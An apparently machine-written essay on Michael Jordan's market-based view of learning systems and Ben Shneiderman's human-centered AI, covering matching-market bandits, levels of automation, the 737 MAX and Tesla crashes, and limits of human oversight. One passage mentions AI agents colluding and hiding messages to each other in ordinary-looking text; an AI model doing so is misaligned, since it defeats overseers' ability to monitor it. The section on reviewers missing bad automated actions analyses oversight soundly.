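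A rota, like the charge, would bring the average travel time down to 32 minutes, but it would ignore who was in a hurry. If all drivers value their time equally, the charge leaves everyone as badly off as at 35 minutes, because those on the highway pay exactly what they save. The whole gain, worth about 2,800 minutes a day, goes to whoever collects the money. Drivers gain nothing if a private company keeps it, but each gains the equivalent of nearly 3 minutes if the city shares it out equally.

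Some crowds spread out without anyone being charged. Jordan describes a maze in which mice learn that the left side has twice as much food as the right. A mouse on its own would do best by always going left, but real mice go left only about two-thirds of the time. Suppose 30 mice share a maze with 20 pellets on the left and 10 on the right. The habit gives them about one pellet each, whereas if they all went left, they would waste the 10 on the right. Andrew Lo, who had written one of the commentaries on Jordan's essay, helped develop the theory that evolution produced the habit for this reason.

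### Learning what to want

An employer on a freelancing website often doesn't know which of several strangers will do the job well, and has to find out by hiring them while other employers compete for the same people. In *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*, Liu, Mania and Jordan (2019) analyzed what happens when everyone on one side of a market is learning this way.

The "bandits" are slot machines. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts must try each one enough to find the best, but loses money by playing the poor ones. Liu and colleagues had several gamblers share the same row and gave the machines preferences about who plays them. In their main application, the gamblers are employers and the machines are workers. Each worker can do one job per round and has a fixed ranking of the employers. After each job, the employer sees how well it went, which depends partly on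 luck.

The aim is a stable matching, in which no employer and worker prefer each other to their assigned partners. An employer and worker who do are called a blocking pair, because they have a reason to abandon the matching and deal with each other directly. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed how to find a stable matching when everyone's preferences are known. Each employer makes an offer to its favourite worker. Workers hold on to their best offer and refuse the others, and refused employers try their next choice until none has anyone left to try. A market can have several stable matchings, and this procedure finds the one best for every employer and worst for every worker.

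Regret measures what an employer loses by having to learn:

regret after n rounds = n × (average value of the stable partner) − (total value the employer can expect to receive)

If an employer's stable partner does work worth 8 points a job on average, and the employer can expect 770 points from its first 100 jobs, its regret is 30 points. When there are several stable matchings, the benchmark for regret can be the employer's best stable partner or, more leniently, its worst.

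In the simplest method, the platform matches every employer with every worker a fixed number of times, then collects the employers' rankings and settles permanently on one stable matching. Liu and colleagues proved that, with a trial period of the right length, regret against the best stable partner grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round approaches zero. But to choose the right length, the platform must know in advance how small the differences between workers are, which the employers are still trying to learn.

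Their other method has no separate trial period. In every round, each employer gives each worker an optimistic score:

score = average result so far + √(3 log t / 2T)

Here t is the round number and T is the number of times the employer has already hired that worker. The second term is a bonus for unfamiliar workers that shrinks as the employer gets to know them. The platform runs the Gale–Shapley procedure on the new rankings each round. Regret again grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but the proof covers only regret against the worst stable partner.

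An example from the paper, with names added, shows why the guarantee cannot be stronger. Dev is the best worker for Ana, Eve for Ben, and Finn for Cora, and all three employers could have their first choice. But Cora has had lucky results with Dev and wrongly ranks him above Finn. Dev prefers Cora to Ana, so he drops Ana. Ana turns to Eve, who prefers her to Ben. Ben turns to Dev, who prefers him to Cora, and Cora falls back on Finn. Cora ends up with the right worker, while Ana and Ben are stuck with their second choices. Because Cora doesn't work with Dev again, she never discovers that she overrates him. When Liu and colleagues simulated this market, Ana's and Ben's losses rose steadily with the number of rounds, although the two workers Cora confused were almost equally good for her.

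This is the strongest support in the paper for Jordan's view that learning has to be studied in groups. Cora's mistake does not hurt her, so she has no reason of her own to correct it. The outcome is also stable, and Dev and Eve both prefer it because each gets their favorite employer. Stability alone is therefore not enough to determine which of the two matchings is better.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether employers could gain by lying about their rankings. If all the others report their optimistic scores honestly, an employer that lies can do better than it would with its best stable partner by at most a logarithmic amount, so lying gains little when there is only one stable matching. Liu and colleagues leave open whether, when there are several, a liar could do much better than it would with its worst stable partner.

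The model differs greatly from the Martian's city. It has no prices, its workers already know their own preferences, and in the main results a central platform computes every match. The paper also includes a slower method that needs no platform. *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (2020), by the same three researchers and Feng Ruan, studies that version of the problem. Others are still extending the work, as in *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* (2026).

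### Building in incentives

Jordan gradually turned this research into a programme for the whole field. He told Omaar (2020), in *5 Qs for Dr. Michael I. Jordan*, that the latest wave of AI had focused narrowly on systems that take in vast amounts of data, and that it needed microeconomics and market design. A year later Pretz (2021), in *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*, profiled him for The Institute, the magazine of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body. He told The Institute (2021) that "market mechanisms can structure the learning process", for example by rewarding learners for gathering data that others need, and that he wanted the resulting markets to be "attentive to social welfare". In slides for a conference talk, Jordan (2023) called autonomy "a secondary goal at best" and gave at least equal priority to thinking about collectives.

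Jordan's 2025 paper, "A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI", applies the idea to large language models. He argues that a model resembles a culture as much as a person, because it draws on the writing of a vast number of people. Search engines also used that writing, but they sent readers back to the websites it came from. A chatbot answers the question directly, so the writers lose their visitors and get nothing in exchange.

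Jordan thinks a better-designed market could pay musicians, and his example is United Masters, a company on whose board he sits. It connects musicians with listeners and with brands that need songs for advertising. When a brand uses a song, the musician is paid immediately, and other brands can see how the audience reacted. Jordan reports that more than 1.5 million musicians have signed up, though that figure doesn't show how many of them earn a living from it.

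The paper's most developed example concerns people who know more than they admit. Suppose a drug trial costs a company $20 million and 5 per cent of useless drugs pass by luck. If approval is worth $200 million, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect to receive only $10 million from a trial, so it does not run one. If approval is worth $2 billion, it can expect $100 million, and the regulator will receive many useless drugs. The usual 5 per cent standard does not prevent this, because it is set without regard to why companies apply.

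The regulator could tighten the test until only 1 useless drug in 100 passes. The company would then expect to get back only the $20 million it staked, so cheating would no longer be profitable. Statisticians call a measure of evidence an "e-value" if it averages no more than 1 when there is no real effect. Here the e-value is the payout per dollar staked, which is 100 when a drug passes and 0 when it fails, so it averages 1 for useless drugs. Jordan and three co-authors proved that contracts of this kind remove the profit from cheating if and only if they can be written in terms of e-values. The regulator doesn't need to know which drugs the company believes in, but it does need a good estimate of what approval is worth.

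In the abstract for a January 2026 talk, Jordan explicitly stated the assumption behind all this, that agents may share their data, tell the truth and cooperate only when they gain by it (University of Oxford, 2026). Jordan was due to lecture on the same theme at the London School of Economics in October 2026, with the economist Maximilian Kasy as discussant.

### Money, bystanders and regulators

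A price reflects both how much people want something and how much money they have, without separating the two. Suppose the highway charge is $3 and taking the highway saves 7.5 minutes. A driver who values an hour at $40 will pay, because the time saved is worth $5 to them, but a driver who can only afford to value an hour at $16 will not, because the same time is worth $2. Yet arriving on time may matter more to the second driver.

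Jordan acknowledges part of this. In the 2026 interview he pointed out that airline passengers who pay more may do so because they need to travel, not just because they are rich. But his 2025 paper defines a contract's social welfare as the total difference between what people are willing to pay and what they do pay. By that measure, a benefit to a rich person counts for more than the same benefit to a poor one.

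Food markets have failed in this way. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943 happened because rice had become too expensive for rural labourers, even though there was not much less food than in earlier years. The market still worked in the sense that merchants responded to prices, but a Martian who assumed its purpose was to feed people would have been badly wrong.

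This objection applies more to prices than to the other mechanisms Jordan calls markets. Liu and colleagues list school admissions and kidney exchanges among the uses of stable matching, and both can take account of people's preferences without selling to the highest bidder. A city could also charge for the highway and give the money back, or give poorer drivers a discount. Each of these remedies requires someone to decide what the market should achieve.

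Markets also fail when a deal harms people who have no part in it, which economists call an externality. In the congestion example, drivers ignore the delay they cause others, which wastes nearly 3 minutes per person until an authority imposes a charge. But the calculation leaves out the people who live on the side road, where the "best" split raises traffic from 250 cars to 625. An engineer could include the added noise and dirty air, but only after recognizing that residents are affected and finding a way to measure the harm.

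Jordan thinks markets need regulation, and he wants regulators to use the same mathematics as designers. His example is a market in personal data. Users give data to a platform in return for a service, and the platform sells the data to other companies. To protect its users, the platform can add random noise to the data, which attracts more users but lowers the price buyers will pay. Economists can calculate the equilibrium, the point at which nobody gains by changing only their own decision, for each minimum level of privacy the law might require. A regulator could then compare the total benefit to users, platforms and buyers, and choose the rule with the highest total.

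That would be an improvement on guesswork, but a total can hide one group's losses. For example, a strict rule might give users 5 units of benefit, platforms 4 and buyers 3, while a looser one gives them 2, 5 and 7. The looser rule has the higher total, 14 to 12, but users, whose privacy was the reason for having a rule, lose more than half of their benefit. Jordan also expects new occupations to develop around data, such as auditors, brokers and insurers, and to provide "touch points" where regulators can intervene. He offers less on monopoly. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that some online services quickly become monopolies and that he doubted whether competition sets what Spotify pays musicians, but he left the remedy to his economist friends. This is an awkward omission because musicians have little bargaining power in a market with one buyer, however well the software matches them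 with listeners.

### When the traders are machines

Jordan has always allowed for machines as participants in his markets. In his data market, he expects both the platforms and the data buyers to be learning systems, and he lists collusion among the things that connected learners may do. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) is about such markets and draws on research into secret collusion, in which AI agents hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. On the highway, agents that bid on behalf of drivers might learn to collude to keep the charge low, and the congestion would return.

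Honest agents would also weaken Jordan's argument for prices. A driver who pays the charge knows that a child is ill. An agent that pays it has to learn this from the driver or guess from past behaviour, and Jordan said the recommendation app could not guess well enough. If agents guess badly, prices will reflect their mistakes as well as people's wishes. If they guess well, the app's makers could have done so too, which weakens one of Jordan's main reasons for preferring markets to central prediction.

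The Martian would have no reason to object if machines did all the trading, because food would still reach the city and the system would be just as intelligent by the Martian's definition. Jordan, however, objects to leaving people out on moral grounds. He writes that the goals of the humans in these systems are "to be understood and respected, not designed". Engineers would have to build this commitment into a market deliberately, because a market can run smoothly without it.

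## Automation and human control as two separate scales

Jordan wanted engineers to respect people's goals when they design a market, and Shneiderman asked the same of those who design a single product, such as a camera or a car. In his 2020 paper "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy", Shneiderman called for designers to aim for high automation and high human control together, a programme he named human-centered AI (HCAI). He rejected engineers' usual assumption that the more a machine does, the less its user can decide.

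### Scales with a trade-off built in

His main target was a list of ten levels of automation that the MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. The right-hand column below, which Sheridan and Verplank did not include, shows what each level leaves to the person.

| Level | The computer | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
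| 2 | Offers all the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses from a short list |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts it or thinks of another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Says yes or no |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the person objects | Has a limited time to veto |
| 7 | Acts, then reports what it did | Finds out afterwards |
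| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Can ask afterwards |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Has no part |

A satnav that suggests a single route is at level 4, and a phone that installs an update overnight unless its owner cancels is at level 6. Each step up the list transfers some control from the person to the computer. No level describes a machine that does most of the work while its user keeps a lot of control over it.

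*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the list by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers could then choose a different level of automation for each stage. A smoke alarm, for example, automates the first two and lets people decide whether to leave the building, while a sprinkler automates all four. Shneiderman thought the stages helped, but he still saw full automation as the model's underlying goal. That reading fits poorly with the model's stated purpose, which was to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

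In 2014 the Society of Automotive Engineers adopted a similar scale for self-driving cars, in which each level leaves the driver less to do. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car controls one function, such as its speed, and at level 2 it can steer and control its speed together, with the driver's hands off the wheel and foot off the pedal. At level 3 the car takes over the safety-critical driving in some conditions. At level 4 it does all the driving in certain areas and weather, and at level 5 it drives anywhere a person could.

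Others had criticized such scales before Shneiderman. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected", and in 2012 a report for the US Defense Science Board called them unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development. But people continued to treat automation and human control as a trade-off. In its guidebook for designers, Google told them to assess whether to automate a task or augment the person doing it, though it added that the two could work together. Shneiderman admitted that his own textbooks had repeated the one-dimensional scale.

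### The two-scale diagram

Shneiderman replaced the line with a square. Automation increases from left to right, and human control from bottom to top, which gives four quadrants:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano, bicycle, baking | Phone camera, elevator |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, anti-lock brakes, pacemaker |

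Shneiderman did not want every product in the top right. At the top left are activities that people enjoy doing themselves, such as playing the piano, where automation would defeat the purpose. At the bottom right are actions that have to happen before anyone could intervene, such as inflating an airbag, which takes a few hundredths of a second. This quadrant also holds routine tasks that engineers understand well, such as changing gear. Because users can't correct these machines in time, he asked for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring once they are in use.

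Shneiderman places complex, poorly understood tasks at the top right, especially if the circumstances keep changing. His cautionary example is Google Flu Trends, a system launched in 2008 to predict flu outbreaks from people's Google searches. It worked for a while, but its programmers had not foreseen that people would begin to search differently and that Google would revise its search algorithms. After these changes, the predictions failed so badly that Google closed the site. Shneiderman proposes combining the machine's speed, sensors and computing power with people who can notice when something has changed.

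A task's place on the two scales can also change over time. Elevators once had human operators, but automation now does most of the job because an elevator shaft is a very standardized place. Shneiderman wrote that proven designs could run with more automation and less human supervision. So he objects only to making autonomy the goal for tasks that nobody yet understands well, and his reasoning would support giving machines more of that work if they became dependable at it.

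Shneiderman added a danger zone along two edges of the square. Excessive automation is at the far right, and excessive human control, which leaves people free to make deadly mistakes, is at the top. The usual remedy for excessive human control is an interlock, a device that blocks an action in dangerous conditions. Some car ignitions test the driver's breath for alcohol before starting, a jet's reverse thrusters work only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven stays locked above 600°F. Later writers have blurred the distinction between these extremes and the rest of the square. The survey *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes high automation with low control as over-automation, and the reverse as over-control, which would wrongly make airbags an example of the first and pianos an example of the second.

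How fast a machine must act does not by itself determine where it belongs on the two scales. In the 2020 paper, Shneiderman grouped defensive weapons with airbags because neither leaves time for a person to intervene. But in his 2021 essay "Human-Centered AI", published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he wrote that no weapon should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong. He had reason for caution, since the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War.

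### Whether the scales are really separate

Shneiderman told TechTalks that designers could combine high automation "for some tasks" with high human control "for creative and personal preference tasks", in an article that The Next Web republished in 2022 as *Why we need human-centered AI*. A phone camera, for example, sets the exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while its user chooses the subject and the moment. But if this is all he means, the second scale is unnecessary. A designer could give each task its own level on the old list, much as Parasuraman and colleagues did with their stages. The trade-off would still hold for each task and would disappear only when someone added the tasks together.

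Focusing is a better example because it combines automation and human control in one task. The camera picks a point to focus on, and if it picks a nearby bush instead of the person behind it, the user can see this on the screen and touch the person's face. The focus is fully automatic when the user is content with it and fully under the user's control otherwise. Automation and control can coexist because control is an ability, and people can have an ability without using it. The ten levels mostly describe who makes the decision, so they leave out control that the user has but doesn't use.

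Shneiderman named two difficulties that he had not solved: people lose skills that they may need when the automation fails, and they find it hard to stay alert when they have little to do. Christopher Wickens, one of the three researchers who devised the four stages, describes a similar trade-off in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), where he defends the stages and levels as a "tradeoff model" that designers can still use. The more a machine does, the better the results while it works, and the less ready people are to take over when it stops working. This may well be true even if automation and human control are separate scales in principle, so adding a second scale does not refute Wickens.

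Shneiderman did not provide units for either axis. He listed objective measures of control and autonomy as future work, and without them people can easily disagree about where a product belongs. A mousetrap and an airbag both do their whole job without human help, yet he puts them at opposite ends of the automation scale. He seems to be counting how sophisticated the machinery is as well as how much of the task it takes over.

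The control scale has the same problem. Shneiderman presents the elevator as high in both automation and human control, since riders choose a floor, watch their progress and can rely on the doors not to close on them. Passengers in Waymo's driverless taxis have about as much control, since they choose a destination, watch their progress on a screen and can ask the car to pull over. But his diagram shows the self-driving cars of 2020 as having inadequate human control, and cars with enough control as arriving in 2040. He also thought in 2020 that the vision of passengers reading or sleeping might overstate what was possible within ten years, but Waymo opened its driverless service to the public that year. He was more accurate in expecting regional centres to supervise cars remotely. Waymo has remote staff who advise its cars, although he imagined centres that would manage the traffic flow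 of thousands of cars.

### Four designs for pain relief

The most detailed example in the 2020 paper is a device that gives morphine to people recovering from surgery or dying of cancer. Shneiderman describes one version for each quadrant.

A simple drip, with low automation and low human control, delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals regardless of how the patient feels.

With high automation and low control, a machine chooses the doses based on the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. This design is weak because no sensor measures the pain a person feels. The patient has information the machine lacks, just as Jordan's drivers know why they are in a hurry.

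With low automation and high control, patients squeeze a trigger whenever they want another dose. An interlock prevents overdoses by ignoring the trigger for 6 to 10 minutes after each dose and capping the total over 1 to 4 hours. Suppose, with invented figures, that each dose is 1 milligram and the cap is 30 milligrams in four hours. With a 6-minute lockout, a patient who squeezed at every opportunity would reach the cap in just under three hours. With a 10-minute lockout, the same patient could get only 24 milligrams in four hours and would never reach the cap.

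Shneiderman prefers a design with high automation and high control. Patients still squeeze a trigger, but sensors and machine learning choose a dose suited to the person and the disease. The device can display explanations of how it works and why it limits the drug. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of these devices, deal with power cuts and other failures, review the records and collect data for the next model.

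This would probably be a safer device, but it is a strange example of undiminished human control. Patients using the simpler version set the dose, frequency and total within limits, whereas the advanced version chooses the dose itself. Patients get explanations in return, but they lose some control to the machine, which is the trade-off Shneiderman wanted to escape. Hospital staff gain control because they can now see every device at once. Human control may have increased overall, but much of it has moved from the patient to the hospital, and a diagram with one axis for "human control" can't show that.

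### The Boeing 737 MAX and the 2016 Tesla crash

Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor repeatedly activated it, and 346 people died in two crashes. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed their system could not fail, so they left it out of the pilots' manual, and pilots got no training in how to override it.

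Overconfidence was only part of the cause. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep training to a minimum, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator sessions. The second crash also shows that an override pilots know about can come too late to give them control. By then Boeing had told airlines how to switch the system off, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew did so, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not manually turn the wheel that moves the tail.

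MCAS is also a poor fit for the far right of the diagram. It performed one small task, adjusting the angle of the tail, and pilots use far more elaborate automation on modern airliners every day. The pilots lacked control. The case supports Shneiderman's view that designers should consider control separately from automation, but it offers little evidence about whether a plane can have too much automation.

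His other example is a crash in Williston, Florida, in May 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Shneiderman quotes a warning about introducing automation "because we can", without enough thought for the human element, and attributes it to the official accident report. The quote comes from a separate statement in that report by Christopher Hart, one member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board itself found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

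Much of this supports Shneiderman. Autopilot checked whether drivers were paying attention by sensing their hands on the wheel, which the NTSB considered a poor test because people can touch a steering wheel without looking at the road. Hart added that the name "Autopilot" might lead ordinary drivers to think they need not pay attention, and Shneiderman makes the same complaint.

But the investigators also found that the car had too little automation in one respect. Tesla had not designed the system to recognize a truck crossing its path, so the car neither braked nor sounded a warning. Shneiderman's 2021 essay describes this as a failure to tell a white truck from the sky. Hart said that automation could save tens of thousands of lives "by eventually replacing the driver", since driver error plays a part in more than 90% of crashes. He wanted carmakers to take more care as they worked toward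 full automation, but did not ask them to abandon that goal.

### Rules for interfaces, companies and industries

Shneiderman turned his aim into six rules for interfaces, the Prometheus Principles, named after the Greek god who gave people fire. They descend from the direct manipulation he had championed since 1982. An elevator illustrates most of them:

- The interface is consistent, so people can form an intention and express it. The up and down buttons mean the same on every floor.
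- The objects and actions that matter stay visible, like the number of the floor the elevator has reached.
- Actions are quick, come in small steps and are reversible.
- Every action gets a response. The button lights up.
- The user can see progress as the floor numbers change.
- The machine reports when it has finished, with a tone and an opening door.

Elevators are weak on reversibility, since many have no way to cancel a floor pressed by mistake. A dishwasher is better, because its owner can stop it to add another plate. Reversibility also explains why Shneiderman worries less about market crashes than about plane crashes, which nobody can reverse. Trading algorithms have caused crashes that cost billions within minutes, but the exchange's managers can often repair the damage if it has kept good records.

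He did not think that good interfaces would be enough. Users rarely know how well a company tested its software or whether it hid earlier accidents. His formula "reliable, safe and trustworthy" therefore has three supports: engineering practice makes systems reliable, management makes them safe, and outsiders give people grounds for trust. In "Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice", also from 2020, he expanded the supports into fifteen recommendations. Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, sets them out on a single page:

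| Engineering teams: reliable systems | Companies: a culture of safety | Industries: independent oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trails and tools to analyse them | Leaders who commit to safety | Government regulation |
| Sound software engineering workflows | Hiring and training with safety in mind | External audits by accounting firms |
| Verification and validation testing | Extensive reports of failures and near misses | Insurance that pays for AI failures |
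| Tests for bias | Internal review boards | Civil society organizations |
| Interfaces that explain decisions | Alignment with industry standards | Professional bodies and research institutes |

Many of these come from aviation. Shneiderman wanted a flight data recorder in every robot so that investigators could reconstruct what happened, and he admired the American system through which aviation workers report near misses. The Williston investigation shows why he put recorders first. Only Tesla could retrieve the data from its car, and the NTSB concluded that nobody could analyse such crashes without the manufacturer's help. It asked the government to define a standard set of data for carmakers to record.

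Shneiderman acknowledged that software teams may regard his proposals as a luxury when their rivals are moving fast, that managers may lose interest when a deadline approaches, and that industry experts often dominate the professional bodies that write the industry's standards. He suggested annual safety reports with standard measures, and accepted that some organizations would need years to change.

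Most of Shneiderman's fifteen recommendations have little to do with whether people or machines are in control. A fully driverless car needs a data recorder, an insurer and a regulator at least as much as a car with a driver does. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) of his *Human-Centered AI* noted that some of the material on investigating accidents had little special relevance to AI. This generality makes the recommendations more widely useful, since supporters of autonomy could adopt nearly all of them without accepting the rest of his programme.

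### Supertools, tele-bots, control centres and appliances

"Design Lessons from AI's Two Grand Goals" (Shneiderman, 2020) separates the scientific goal of emulating human abilities from the engineering goal of making useful products. Shneiderman considers both valuable but says that designers go wrong when they apply the lessons of the first to the second, which resembles Jordan's complaint about human-imitative AI. He also claims that human-centered AI overcomes the fifty-year debate between artificial intelligence and intelligence augmentation, which he compares to arguing about iron horses and horses.

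He illustrated the difference with four pairs of metaphors, and each pair has its own chapter in the 2022 book. According to HFES, he clearly prefers one side of every pair.

An intelligent agent makes decisions for the user, while a supertool extends what the user can do. For example, two music services might use the same recommendation algorithm, but the one with sliders for adjusting the recommendations is closer to a supertool.

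A robot teammate behaves like a cooperative colleague, whereas a tele-bot is a machine that a person operates, often from a distance. A tele-bot need not resemble a person. Surgical robots are tele-bots that let a surgeon make finer cuts in hard-to-reach places, while the surgeon still decides where to cut.

Assured autonomy means proving in advance that a machine will behave well by itself. Shneiderman prefers a control centre that shows people what is happening and what will happen next, and keeps a record for later investigation. NASA's Mars rovers have some autonomy by most definitions, since they make some movements on their own, but a room full of operators on Earth manages the mission. The terms "autonomy" and "control centre" can therefore apply to the same machine, and Shneiderman's main requirement is that someone supervise it.

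Social robots have faces, voices or apparent feelings, while active appliances do a job without them. A cash machine, for example, works very well but looks nothing like a bank teller. The TechTalks article in The Next Web also cites Stretch, a commercial product from Boston Dynamics, a company famous for humanoid robots. Stretch moves boxes efficiently without looking like a warehouse worker.

In the 2021 essay, Shneiderman applied this preference to old age. Conventional AI might produce a robot that clears the dinner table and fills the dishwasher, which he thought would erode human agency. He proposed small dishwashers built into or beside the table, where older people could slide in their own plates. This is a good idea for people who can still lift a plate, but the robot may allow someone who can't to keep eating at home instead of moving into care, which would give them more control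 over their own life. Which design gives more control depends on what the person can do unaided, and people who are losing their strength may need more automation every year.

### Whether a computer can be a teammate

Shneiderman objects most firmly to the second metaphor. "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners," he wrote in the 2020 paper. He has three main reasons. First, the word encourages designers to copy people and neglect what computers do better, such as searching huge databases or sensing what no human can. Second, it obscures responsibility, which he had called the central issue in his 1997 debate with Pattie Maes. If an operation goes wrong, the surgeon and the hospital have to answer for it, and nobody can discipline a robot. Third, people at work want to please, inspire and respect one another, and computers have no such feelings. His alternative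 was "Humans in the group; computers in the loop", as he put it in Issues in Science and Technology.

The phrase "co-active partners" refers to a 2014 paper by Matthew Johnson and several colleagues, who work on robots that cooperate with people. Johnson is an unlikely opponent for Shneiderman, who quotes with approval a 2013 attack on the "seven deadly myths" of autonomous systems that Johnson wrote with Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and David Woods. These researchers share his dislike of autonomy as a goal, and they turned to teamwork because machines that work alone had caused so much trouble.

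In a 2004 article on making automation a "team player", Gary Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Paul Feltovich argued that automation often fails the way a bad colleague does. It doesn't signal what it is about to do, it is hard to redirect, and it may stop suddenly without warning that it is having trouble. They wanted machines that show their status and intentions, take direction and negotiate about goals, but they said that no machine then in prospect could enter fully into the kind of agreement that binds human teams. The roboticist Robin Murphy has given a practical reason for taking coordination seriously. Her "law" is that robots always turn out less autonomous than planned, and that this exposes a lack of ways for them to coordinate with the people involved.

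The two sides ask for much the same things. Johnson's team wanted machines to be observable, predictable and directable, and Shneiderman wants them to be "comprehensible, predictable and controllable". The pilots of the 737 MAX would have benefited from a system that met either set of requirements.

One difference is that teamwork runs in both directions. Johnson and his colleagues consider what the machine needs to know about the person as well as what the person needs to know about the machine. When two people carry a stretcher downstairs, each adjusts to the other's pace, and a robot at one end would have to do the same. The person at the other end could not easily control it with a joystick while holding the stretcher. Barbara Grosz, who replied to Jordan's essay in 2019, had argued since the 1990s that designers must build the ability to collaborate into a system from the start and cannot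 add it later.

The other difference between a teammate and a tool is that a good teammate speaks up unprompted when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Shneiderman does accept interlocks that refuse an order, such as the one that stops a jet pilot from engaging reverse thrust in the air. But an interlock follows a fixed rule that everyone can learn in advance. To object to a bad plan, a machine has to work out what the person is trying to achieve, and Shneiderman has doubted that software can do this ever since his debate with Maes. That doubt is harder to maintain now that people routinely ask chatbots to find the flaws in their plans.

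Shneiderman's argument about responsibility does not depend on what machines can work out, and it is compatible with calling them teammates. Members of a human team can have very different duties, and a surgeon remains responsible for an operation in which a student assists. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) applies the same reasoning in a framework for schoolteachers, which combines Shneiderman's two scales with the ideas of Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who studied how people think with the help of tools and of one another. Under this framework, teachers may collaborate closely with a chatbot, but they keep authority over the decisions that matter to their pupils, including whether to use it at all.

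## Whether people keep control of highly automated systems in practice

A teacher can have formal authority over a chatbot and still accept everything it suggests. In Shneiderman's example of a phone camera, the user can correct the focus because there is time to look at the screen and mistakes are obvious. But many automated systems work faster than their users can follow, or on problems their users cannot judge, so people may be able to intervene but not to do it well.

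### What a passenger controls in an elevator

Setting what a system does, adjusting it and stopping it are separate abilities, and people often have one without the others. Someone who posts a letter chooses where it goes but can't redirect it on the way. A train passenger can pull the emergency cord to stop the train but can't choose its route.

In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman used the elevator as an example both of a machine that leaves people in control and of a job that computers can take over once conditions are standardized. The two uses are compatible because passengers choose the destination but not how the elevator gets there. They press a button for their floor and can press another to get out early if they change their minds. They cannot adjust the speed or the order of the stops, and software decides which of several elevators to send. Firefighters and moving crews have override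 controls that passengers lack.

Before automation, passengers told a human operator which floor they wanted, and the operator worked the lever. Automation kept the passengers' choice of destination but ended the operator's control of the motion. So the elevator does show that people can keep control over the goals of a highly automated system, but not that anyone keeps control over how it does the work. Few passengers mind, because a floor number fully specifies the task. But if someone asks a computer to tidy up a project folder, the question of whether to delete old drafts may come up only halfway through. For open-ended tasks like this, people need to be able to adjust and reverse what the machine does.

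Shneiderman left the measurement of control to future work. How often people step in is easiest to count, but it is a poor measure of whether they can. A driver who hasn't touched the brake for an hour may be asleep or may have had no reason to brake. A better test is to introduce a fault and see whether the person stops the system in time.

### The ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which Shneiderman's paper cites, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to people who supervise machines in industrial plants. Designers tended to see operators as unreliable, so they automated whatever they could and left operators with the rest, as Licklider had noticed in 1960. Operators also gained two new jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

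People are bad at both monitoring an automated plant and taking over when something goes wrong. Experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can help, but somebody has to notice if it breaks. To take over, operators need skills that fade without practice, and they need to know what the plant has been doing, which they learn mostly by running it. Because they take over when something unusual has gone wrong, they need more skill than operators did under manual control. Bainbridge pointed out that the operators of her time had learned by running plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

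She saw a further problem when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people. If the operator disagrees with the computer, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She did not reject automation, but concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

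The volume of work is a problem even for a reviewer who never tires. In an invented example, one in 100 of a machine's actions is bad. A reviewer can read 200 actions a day, chosen at random, and catches 90 per cent of the bad ones among them.

| | 200 actions a day | 2,000 actions a day | 2,000 a day, with a tenth of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Bad actions the reviewer reads | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
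| Bad actions the reviewer catches | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Bad actions that slip through | 0.2 | 18.2 | 1.82 |

When the machine takes ten times as many actions, 91 times as many bad ones get through. More careful review would hardly help, since even a perfect reviewer would miss 18 of the 20 bad actions. If the machine also became ten times more reliable, about nine times as many bad actions would still get through as at the start.

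Choosing the right actions to read would help more. If software could pick out a suspicious tenth of the actions that contained 18 of the 20 bad ones, the reviewer would catch 16.2 of the 20 and miss 3.8. But the reviewer would depend on the software and would rarely see what it failed to flag. The same problem would arise in Shneiderman's hospital control centre, where staff watch hundreds of morphine devices.

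### Whether people and machines do better together

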